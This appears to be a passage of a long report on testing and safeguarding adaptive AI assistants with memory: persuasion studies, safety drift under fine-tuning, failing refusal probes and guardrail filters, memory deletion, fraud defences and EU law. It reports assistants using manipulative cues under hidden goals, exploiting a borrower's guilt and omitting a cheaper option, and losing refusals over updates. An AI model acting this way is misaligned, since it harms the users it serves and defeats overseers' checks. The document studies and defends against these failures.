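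*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for recording how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then talk to GPT-5, which argues against their initial view. They rate the claim again after each of its messages. If someone's ratings go from 30 to 60, then to 50 and 45, a before-and-after test records a change of 15 points and misses the 30-point jump after the first message.

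Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved only about 4 points on average. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, with a large early shift and then a partial return. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The algorithm had to divide people somehow, and the split mostly reflects how far they moved, so it doesn't prove that there are two distinct kinds of people. But it is a good reason to report the whole range of changes and not just the average.

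Asking people the same questions repeatedly can change their answers, for example by encouraging them to stick to their last one. Researchers could check for this by giving a random half of each group only the first and last questions. If the final answers differed between the halves, that would show the extra questions had affected people.

### What simulated users can and cannot replace

Developers will want to test on simulated users, which cost far less than human participants and cannot be harmed. But models that play people can be persuaded in ways that people are not. Moore and colleagues had several leading models try to persuade simulated users, and compared them with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the user, this program ranked second of six persuaders. In one conversation about whether governments should be able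 to censor the internet, it moved the simulated user's agreement from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect.

The researchers then built a simulated user with an explicit set of linked beliefs. Software breaks each message into separate claims, works out which beliefs they support or undermine, and adjusts the probability of each belief. The repetitive program ranked last with this user. Another model rated how humanlike the conversations were on a scale of 100, giving the new simulated user 81, real participants 80, and the ordinary simulated users about 64. But the new simulated user was only slightly better than the ordinary ones at predicting how real people's beliefs changed.

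Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations with simulated users, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model had explicit instructions and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A model playing a stubborn user may keep arguing long after a person would have changed the subject.

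Simulation is better for finding problems than for estimating uplift. Developers could run thousands of artificial histories to find the kinds of notes that lead an assistant to use guilt or omit important facts, then test those cases on people. Tests with a simulated borrower can help reveal that an assistant exploits guilt, but they cannot establish how often this would make a real borrower take out a loan.

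### People at greater risk

An average can hide serious harm to a small group, like the 2% of simulated users whom a model learned to single out in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Suppose adaptation raises bad choices among 2% of users from 20% to 60% and has no effect on anyone else. The overall share rises by only

0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points

Detecting this in a random sample would take about 40,000 people per group. Among affected users, about 20 per group would be enough, although researchers might have to screen 1,000 people to find each group of 20. So a test that recruits people who are lonely, in debt or recently bereaved is much more informative than a larger test of the general public, provided the researchers have guessed correctly who is at risk.

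But these are also the people whom researchers should be most reluctant to expose to a manipulative assistant. Researchers can reduce the risk by first giving the model invented histories of vulnerable people and measuring whether it treats them differently. If it does, the developer has a problem to fix and may not need to test how well the manipulation works. If it doesn't, a study with volunteers could begin by giving the model neutral instructions, and later give it a hidden goal only for minor decisions. People in an acute crisis should not take part.

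### Research ethics

An experiment on manipulation has to deceive people to some extent, because participants who know the assistant's goal will respond differently. Akbulut and colleagues limited the harm by using invented products and small bonuses. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, and took a compulsory quiz on it. Moore and colleagues warned people that the subject might be contentious and let them stop at any time, but told them only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

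A study of memory raises harder problems because participants might confide in the assistant for weeks before it uses what they said against them. Researchers could tell participants at the start that the assistant may have a hidden aim in some sessions, without saying which. This might make people warier, so that the study underestimates the uplift. But warnings did not remove the advantage of tailored ads in the experiments by Carrella and colleagues, so the underestimate may be small.

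Researchers should also pay every participant the value of the better bonus plan, whichever plan they chose, and delete the memories and adapters when the study ends unless they agree to further use. An explanation may not fully reverse a change of mind, since AI conversations in earlier research still had a small effect on opinions months later. A follow-up a few weeks after the study would show whether people needed more help.

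These precautions limit what an experiment can establish. Moore and colleagues let some participants discuss real decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 influenced their views on these too. But it would be unethical to have an assistant push someone towards the wrong choice in such a decision. Researchers can measure the effect when only a small bonus is at stake, but they have to infer what the same assistant might do to someone considering a loan for his mother's care.

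### Choosing which adapted states to test

An adaptive system has a different version for each user, so testing it with a single invented history is not enough. A useful set of histories would include an empty memory, a week of use, a year of use, and notes that are wrong, out of date or about someone else who shares the account. Some histories should contain the events most likely to cause trouble, such as repeated complaints about refusals or a high rating for something the assistant should not have done. The order of events and the timing of the test also matter, because the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied would have passed a test at round 50.

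Testers should create the memory states they test by running the whole system rather than writing the notes themselves. A pilot with volunteers could supply realistic memories, and testers could then run the same refusal and manipulation tests on the system in each state.

With separate adapters, testers can use a random sample to estimate how many are unsafe. Suppose they test 300 and all of them pass. If 1% of all adapters were unsafe, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

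0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The testers could therefore be fairly confident that the true share of unsafe adapters is below about 1%. But a service with 10 million users could still have up to 100,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers' adapters resemble those of later users. A random sample would have to be far larger to find rare failures, so testers should also search for them deliberately, starting with the histories that caused problems for simulated users.

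### When to test again

An adaptive system should always be tested again when it gets a different base model, a new way of writing or selecting notes, access to another source such as email, or a new signal to learn from, such as sales. OpenAI's 2026 change to ChatGPT's memory would be an example, since it altered what the system could bring into a conversation without requiring retraining of the underlying model.

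Gradual changes are harder to catch. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each update, too little for most monitoring to notice. After 50 updates, the share remaining is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%

This is a loss of about 40%. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss it. Comparing each version with the one that passed the original tests would reveal a loss of more than 5% by the sixth update. This arithmetic is only an illustration, since real losses may not be steady, but it is a strong reason to keep the original version as the reference.

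The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that test reports should include how long their results are valid and what would trigger a new evaluation. A time limit alone would not have caught the customer-service agent's sudden change, which followed a single refund. Operators could also retest after unusual events, such as a cluster of complaints, a sharp rise in sales to one kind of customer, or a high rating for an answer that broke the rules.

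Full tests are impractical to run after every update, so the Initiative proposes checking whether the parts of the model responsible for refusals are still intact. Work by Cao and colleagues suggests that this could be possible, but that a check in the wrong place would be misleading. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal numbers, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the original models, then used the same probes on fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Versions that had lost more of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at this point also had larger increases in compliance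 with harmful requests.

A check at that point could give early warning after a weight update, and any limit on drift would need such a measurement. It would do less to protect the borrower. He asks an ordinary question about paying for a nursing home, which no assistant should refuse, so a probe for harmful requests would detect nothing. The operator would have to put the borrower's notes in the assistant's memory and check whether the answer mentions his brother's offer.

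## Safeguards in the system and the service

If the lender's assistant fails that last check and leaves out the brother's offer, the operator could stop it from storing some kinds of information, limit how much stored information changes its behaviour, or make what it has learned easier to remove. Banks and the borrower himself can also limit the harm from a bad answer or a scam.

### Before the system learns

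An operator can start by storing less. A loan assistant needs a record of what the borrower owes, but not a note about his guilt. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the ChatGPT memories they examined, and concluded that ChatGPT may save sensitive information.

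Some of those memories may predate the rule, and the rule also depends on the model's judgement. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) considers keeping each detail, making it vaguer or removing it. For example, "owes $9,200 on two cards" could become "has some card debt". The paper found that language models are poor at predicting how little data a task needs.

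Users may lose little if a system uses less of their personal information. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that, on an artificial benchmark, 5% of the text of a conversation history worked as well as the whole history. However, the relevant 5% depends on the question, so the operator may still have to store the rest.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. They preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7% of the time and the one without memories 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. But the study left out questions that depended on earlier conversations, where memory should help most.

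Limits on storage don't stop an assistant from drawing out new information. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 80 conversations for each of 300 users, whose attributes, such as income and disability, came from US census data. By the later conversations, a model could infer more about users whose assistant had a memory than about those whose assistant had none. The assistant's replies often took something from an earlier conversation for granted, and the user confirmed it or let it pass. The borrower's assistant might begin a reply with "Since you don't want to let your mother down". If he responds only to the rest of the message, the assistant may record this guess as a fact in its notes about him.

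The simulated users could not easily avoid having their personal attributes inferred. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the right answer, and refusing to discuss health insurance made the model more likely to guess that the user had none. A short instruction telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes worked better, cutting correct inferences to about the level seen without memory while keeping most of the improvement in answers. Filtering users' messages or anonymising the notes lost much of that improvement.

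The instruction is easy to add, but only the operator can add it, and a lender that profits from borrowers' guilt has no reason to. Users could protect themselves with software that rewords their questions. Dash and colleagues trained models to do this, and over 94% of the reworded questions hid the sensitive information while keeping a similar meaning. Rewording works for a question about a rash, but a borrower can't get good advice about a loan if the software hides his debts.

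Operators can also screen text before it changes a model's memory or weights. In a November 2026 test, *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that screening incoming text worked better than checking the adaptation itself. But such screens look for harmful requests, and would probably pass everything the borrower writes about his mother.

Some filters read the model's internal numbers instead of the text, so they can go wrong when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such filters to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with ordinary published updates. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The filters still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so testing the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. Resetting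 the cut-off with a stored set of harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine cases in the study's first phase. An operator with a separate adapter for each user might need to reset the cut-off for each adapter.

### When a note reaches the prompt

In an assistant with frozen weights, a saved note has no effect until the software puts it in the prompt. Most memory systems choose notes by their similarity to the question, so a request for help with a work email can bring in the user's medical history. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate for this step called MemGate, a small neural network that compares each candidate note with the question and weakens the parts of the note's numerical representation that don't suit the task.

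In a personal agent running GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut the rate at which notes from one area of life improperly influenced another from 27.0% to 3.5%. The agent's score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. With only 9 million weights, the gate adds very little delay.

The borrower is a harder case because his guilt is relevant to his question about the loan. A gate that tests relevance could let in the note about guilt and might even exclude his brother's offer as a family matter. The operator would also need a rule about how the assistant uses relevant notes. For example, the rule could require the assistant to list every source of money in the notes before recommending a loan.

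### Limits on how far weights may move

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn. One way to do this is to freeze the layers most involved in refusals, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier findings that freezing safety-related weights does not ensure safety.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, explain why. A layer multiplies its input, h₀, by its weights, W₀. If training changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the result changes by

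W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh

Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero, but W₀Δh remains because earlier layers can still change the input. Peng and colleagues therefore constrain both with a method called CWAC. It removes the part of each weight update that would alter the layer's output on harmful requests, and penalises changes in internal features associated with refusal. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three harmless training tasks.

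| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful responses to malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 66.0% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights (Lisa) | 71.0% | 38.1% |
| Frozen safety layers (SPPFT) | 76.0% | 20.2% |
| Limits on weights and internal features (CWAC) | 87.8% | 9.8% |

The simpler methods made the model safer but interfered with learning, especially in mathematics, where the distance penalty cut accuracy from 75.9% to 35.3%. CWAC avoided this problem, but 24.2% of Mistral-7B's responses were still harmful. The tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and openly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about manipulation.

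An operator could also set a firm limit on distance:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the list of weights that passed the safety tests, θ is the current list, and ε is the greatest distance allowed. This is easy to calculate, but a small change in the weights need not mean a small change in behaviour. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) approximate the loss of a safety skill after a small change, Δθ, as

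loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The matrix F measures how sensitive the model's answers to safety-related prompts are to movement of its weights in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with sensitivities of 2,000 and 0.2. Moving the first by 0.01 causes a loss of ½ × 2,000 × 0.01² = 0.1. Moving the second by the same distance causes a loss of 0.00001, which is 10,000 times smaller, although both moves count equally towards a distance limit.

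Real models may be similarly uneven. Springer and colleagues cite work in which removing 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety collapse. Their theory also predicts that harmless training can start in a safe direction and then curve towards a sensitive one. Under their assumptions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time. If the loss followed that rule and was 0.001 after 10 updates, it would be about 0.26 after 40 (4⁴ = 256 times as large), so an operator who checked only the first few updates would miss most of it.

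It is therefore better to limit changes in behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the tested and current models give to possible answers:

average over reference prompts of Σ p₀(y) ln[p₀(y) / p(y)] ≤ δ

Here p₀(y) and p(y) are the tested and current models' probabilities for answer y, and δ is the limit. Suppose a model used to refuse a harmful request 99% of the time and now refuses it 50% of the time. Counting only refusal and compliance, the divergence is

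0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.50) ≈ 0.64

If that request is one of 1,000 reference prompts and nothing else has changed, the average is only 0.0006. The operator therefore needs a separate limit for safety prompts. Those prompts would have to include notes like the borrower's to protect him.

The evidence on KL divergence as a warning sign is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence on the new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation on one dataset but often a negative correlation on another, with only six results for each comparison. Neither finding is about refusals, so an operator that sets a limit on divergence would have to check that the limit predicts the harm it wants to prevent.

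Frequent checks can also take a lot of computation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines a tolerance for safety drift, but measuring drift as it defines it requires many safety tests during training. It instead proposes filtering out the training examples that cause the most drift.

### Keeping users apart

An assistant that serves many customers must not use one person's data to answer another. Operators often have the model name the customer whose records it is requesting, then check that the user has access to them. This check fails if an employee may see several customers' files and the model picks the wrong one. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested a correctly working check of this kind, and it let through all 26 requests that the models made for data outside the task. In their remedy, the software rather than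 the model selects the customer, using a verified login, and the database returns only that customer's records.

Personal weights need the same separation. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) keep everything learned about a user in a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes and never use it to train the shared model. They detected almost no influence of one user's folder on another's answers. However, they tested only four invented users, whose very different interests made such influence easy to avoid. They also kept the personal adapter small, which limits how closely it can fit a user.

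Keeping a user's adapter in a separate folder also makes it easier to steal. If the base model is public, a thief may be able to load the adapter and question the adapted model about the user. Encryption and access controls can reduce this risk. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's adapter with eight numbers that control shared components. This leaves much less to steal, though the operator still has to protect the user's history and the shared components.

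### Deleting a note and removing a lesson from weights

Some safeguards limit how long an adaptation lasts. An operator could set notes about a loan to expire 90 days after the decision, though a user who came back later would have to explain his situation again. ChatGPT offers temporary chats, which do not create or update memories. Turning memory off is a weaker reset, because past chats remain. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on.

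Deleting a stored note may not remove its contents, because a memory system may have copied them elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant saves the code as a fact and includes it in a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile. If Alice deletes her message, the code remains in the saved fact, the summary and the profile, and perhaps in a backup.

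In the researchers' main test, someone with all the system's files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Giving each item its own key still left 67 recoverable. None were recoverable with the researchers' own system, Linera, which makes the key to each note depend on the keys to everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying the key to Alice's message therefore makes the fact, summary and profile derived from it unreadable, wherever the copies are.

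The drawback is that this also destroys notes that never mentioned the code. If users delete a share p of their messages at random, a note written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on four messages has a 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 130 has a 27% chance. In the test, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of notes written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of those written from whole conversations, close to the predicted rates. The four-message notes also produced better answers, so in this test better deletion did not require worse personalisation. Linera cannot remove a secret that Alice repeated in another message or that someone had already copied out of the system.

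Asking an assistant to forget something is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget. To pass, a system had to remove the information, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories and remain able to learn similar facts later. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two, and most passed on none. These conditions are demanding, but the failures were serious because the systems either left the information easy to extract or deleted far too much.

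Removing one lesson from shared weights is harder than deleting a note because the weights hold no separate record of it. Developers can retrain the model without the data or adjust its weights until it stops giving the unwanted answer, but the second method may only hide the knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that the knowledge returned when developers compressed the model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. In a model with 8 billion weights, the adjustment might move each weight by about 0.000001, while the gap between rounded values is about 0.0008. Rounding therefore erases the adjustment for most weights. A model could pass a deletion test and then recover the knowledge when its developer compresses it to run on a phone.

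A separate adapter avoids this problem if the operator deletes all of it. Schneider and colleagues tested their system without the user's folder, and its answers matched the unpersonalised model's closely enough in 82% to 89% of cases. They attribute the remaining mismatches to random variation, which is plausible because the shared weights had never changed.

Logs help operators trace a bad answer and return to an earlier version, but a full log also preserves what users have deleted. An operator could instead record when each update happened, which notes went into it and how it scored on safety tests, without copying the notes' text. Users would benefit from some of this information too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that public controls let people view and delete memories but give them less information about where a derived memory came from or how to reverse a change.

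### Accounts, disclosure and payments

A company that hosts a model can look for fraud across many accounts. Tailoring makes this harder because every message is different, but hundreds of differently worded messages may still contain the same bank account number or link. Accounts may also share a payment card or follow the same daily schedule. Using these signals means monitoring customers' activity. As with the gambling detector, most alarms may be false because few accounts belong to fraudsters. An alarm could justify a closer look or a temporary limit on messages, but not automatically closing the account.

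Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. In the earlier calculation based on Heiding and colleagues' assumptions, AI tailoring added 11.5 cents of profit per email. If a verified account cost $50, a fraudster would have to send about 435 tailored emails from it to recover that cost from the added profit. Identity checks therefore work best when the company detects fraud quickly. They also deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone hiding from an abusive partner, so a company might require them only for high-volume use.

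Only one participant in Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment worked out unaided that they were talking to an AI, so a label would have given nearly all of them new information. But a criminal won't add the label, and the borrower already knows he is using an AI. It would be more useful to tell him that the lender pays a commission and that the recommendation draws on his notes about his mother. Even that may not be enough, since Carrella and colleagues' warnings did not remove the advantage of tailored ads, and people in the experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite rated advisers with a hidden objective as helpful.

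There is little reason to rely on training people to recognise phishing. Many people in Francia and colleagues' survey said they would open links in emails they knew were fake, and nearly a quarter of recipients clicked on the manually written emails in Czybik and colleagues' test. Neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so training may still help. But advice to look for clumsy or generic messages is less useful against messages tailored to the recipient.

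A call-back lets the target check a request without judging whether the message is genuine. If an email from the nursing home's accounts office asks for a deposit by Friday, the borrower phones the home on the number in his mother's contract, not the number in the email. The check works even if the email contains every detail of his mother's stay. It fails if nobody answers, or if the person he trusts is the fraudster, as in a romance scam.

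A payment delay protects people who don't call. The bank holds a large first payment to a new account for a day or two, which gives the borrower time to mention it to his brother and the bank time to investigate the recipient. The delay also holds up genuine deposits, and a scammer who has months to prepare a victim can tell him to expect the wait.

These measures could also make tailoring less profitable. On the earlier figures, a tailored email brings in 14.5 cents more than a generic one and costs 3 cents more to produce. If call-backs and delays stopped 80% of payments, the extra income would fall to 2.9 cents, slightly less than the extra cost. The 80% is an assumption, and tailored scams might get past these checks more often than generic ones.

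### Criminals who run their own models

The main objection to many of these safeguards is that criminals don't need the company's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and remove its refusals. Nobody else can then see the prompts, close the account or limit how much the weights change. This takes little equipment, as Czybik and colleagues' system needed only small open models and one graphics processor.

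The objection is right about a capable fraudster who needs only public information, since account monitoring and identity checks would at most make him switch to another model. These measures may still stop less capable criminals. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about used ChatGPT daily, even though open models were available. But because some fraudsters may switch models, a company can't count every account it closes as a scam prevented.

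Call-backs, payment delays and banks' efforts to find and close mule accounts work whichever model wrote the message. Protecting stored memories also helps. An open model can write a convincing email from the nursing home, but it has no record of the brother's offer unless someone steals one and supplies it. Storing less, encrypting the notes and deleting them properly all reduce what a thief can supply.

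The objection that criminals have their own models also concerns only people who use a model against someone else. If the lender's assistant exploits the borrower's guilt, on purpose or because of its training, he still needs the limits on its notes, weights and instructions to protect him.

### A worked release decision

A hypothetical company has a budgeting assistant with a memory, frozen weights and a million expected users. The company earns a commission when someone takes out a loan. Before testing, it writes down the conditions for release. It could base some of the tests on *HEAMS* (2026), a suite that checks whether memory systems disclose personal information appropriately, report accurately what they have stored, and correct or delete facts on request.

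| Test | Condition for release | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests with a year of notes | At most 2 points lower than with an empty memory | 1 point lower |
| Answers to 300 invented users whose notes include a cheaper option | None leaves it out | 18 leave it out |
| Extra bad choices with memory, among 8,000 volunteers | 95% confidence interval entirely below 2 points | 0.5 points (−0.8 to 1.8) |
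| 200 requests to delete one fact | At least 190 fully carried out | 122 |
| 3,000 attempts to obtain another user's data | None succeeds | None |

The company should not release the assistant, because it leaves out the cheaper option in 6% of cases and fails to carry out 39% of deletion requests. It does pass the refusal test that a conventional evaluation would emphasise. A good average result in the volunteer trial doesn't make up for these failures, since the volunteers may have included few people in the borrower's position.

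The company makes three changes. The assistant no longer stores notes about emotions, but it keeps notes about offers of money from relatives. It must list every option in the notes before recommending a loan. The software writes notes from a few messages at a time and records their sources, so it can find and delete copies. Because these changes alter what reaches the prompt, the company repeats all the tests, including the volunteer trial.

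This time no answer leaves out the cheaper option, and the system carries out 196 of the 200 deletion requests. The extra share of bad choices is 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.6. The other two results don't change. The assistant now meets every condition, but an increase of 1.6 points, the top of the interval, would mean 16,000 more bad choices among a million people. Finding no failures in 300 cases also can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. The company therefore releases the assistant to 10,000 people first. It does not train the assistant on loan sales, and if it can't delete an individual fact, it offers to erase the assistant's whole memory of that user.

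This approval covers only instructions that the company writes itself. If the company lets lenders write their own, it also needs to run the version of the volunteer trial in which the assistant has a hidden goal. If memory raises the rate of bad choices from 20% to 25% in that trial, as in the earlier example, the company should either keep control of the instructions or turn off memory in the lenders' versions.

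If the company wanted to add an adapter for each user that updates every week, the approval would no longer apply, because the tests covered one set of weights and the company would soon have a million. It would have to test the update process on many kinds of user history, screen the text that goes into each update, and repeat the volunteer trial with the adapters running, including the wrong-person control.

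It would also need a limit on changes in behaviour. Running 200 safety prompts on every adapter each week would mean 200 million answers. A cheaper plan is to run 20 on every adapter and all 200 on a random sample. If an adapter complied with 10% of harmful requests, the chance that 20 independent prompts would catch it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The prompts used to check an adapter should include loan questions with sensitive notes as well as openly harmful requests, and the company should change them regularly. If an adapter fails the check, the user goes back to the shared model with their notes, a version that has already passed. When a user deletes a fact, the company would have to discard that user's adapter and rebuild it from what remains.

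## What laws and company safety frameworks require

The company in that example chose its own conditions for release. To protect the company's users, a law or published safety framework would have to cover manipulation tailored to one person and still apply after the assistant had changed during use, and few existing rules do both.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. The definition of an AI system in Article 3 includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the Act covers both assistants with frozen weights and those that keep learning. The definition itself creates no duties for systems that adapt.

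*Article 5* of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

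The borrower's debts might count as an economic situation, but guilt about his mother is not on the list. To challenge the use of that guilt, a regulator would have to show that the lender's assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on health or financial interests. An unaffordable loan could qualify, while a slightly overpriced one might not. The lender could also point out that, under the same recital, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission publishes guidelines on the Act, but its *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

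It could be hard to prove that manipulation changed a particular decision. In the earlier example of a trial with invented figures, among people whose assistant had a memory, 12% chose the worse plan when the assistant had neutral instructions and 25% did so when it had a hidden goal. If the hidden goal steered nobody away from the worse plan, it changed the decisions of 13 out of every 25 people who chose that plan, or 52%, but nobody could tell from the trial which people those were. A borrower could therefore show only that the assistant was slightly more likely than not to have changed his decision, although a regulator acting for all the borrowers would have a stronger case.

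The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes that the bans cover a system's effects as well as its objective, and concludes that they do not require intent. If so, they would cover manipulation that a system learns from approval ratings. But a company could still argue that a technique nobody chose was not "purposefully" manipulative.

The bans apply to the use of a system as well as its release, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant learned to exploit guilt before or after launch. However, they don't require the company to look for such behaviour. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

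Other European law may reach cases that these bans miss. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading omissions. It also treats exploiting a misfortune that impairs a consumer's judgement as a sign of undue influence, if the trader knows about the misfortune. An assistant with notes on the mother's illness fits that description well, and the directive does not require significant harm. The best argument that the AI Act still leaves a gap is that regulators usually need a complaint or other evidence before they act, and a borrower who never learns that the assistant left out his brother's offer has little reason to complain.

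### Systems that keep learning

The Act's rules for systems that learn after release apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. An assistant that assesses loan applications would therefore be high-risk, while one that only recommends loans probably would not.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to an assistant that saves its guess about a user's guilt as a fact, but an accurate note about someone's guilt may not be biased.

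Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification to a high-risk system. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes through learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series.

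The provider has a reason to make those limits broad, because broader limits mean fewer new assessments later. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. A lender could therefore set broad limits for its own assistant, and nobody outside the company would have to agree that they were safe unless a regulator investigated.

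The comparison works even less well for general assistants because, as CERRE points out, they usually have no original conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare a changed one with. CERRE also gives the example of an employer who uses the vendor's own settings to lower a recruitment system's cut-off for the shortlist. The risk may change even though the code and training data do not. Notes stored in an assistant's memory can change its risk in the same way.

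These high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would have applied.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
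|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

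If a private operator's system is already on sale when the high-risk rules start, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A company could release a credit-scoring assistant in November 2027, let it learn from customers for years, and argue that learning was always part of the design. The Omnibus does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

### The Code of Practice

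Companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. They can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that don't follow it may face closer scrutiny and must show in other ways that they comply.

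Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks, notes CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explicitly covers personalised targeting and influence over several turns of conversation. This is the closest match in current European rules to the concern about adaptive systems.

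But the chapter covers influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. It also binds the company that supplies the model, not the lender that adds instructions and a memory. The supplier could judge its model's risk acceptable without seeing the notes that make the lender's version dangerous.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Act's legal duties still apply to Meta.

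### Profiling and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to an assistant's notes about a user whether or not the AI Act treats the assistant as high-risk. Using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's finances, health or behaviour counts as profiling. The operator needs a legal basis for profiling and must collect no more data than the purpose requires. Health data have extra protection, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A correct guess that someone is depressed may therefore need the same protection as a diagnosis.

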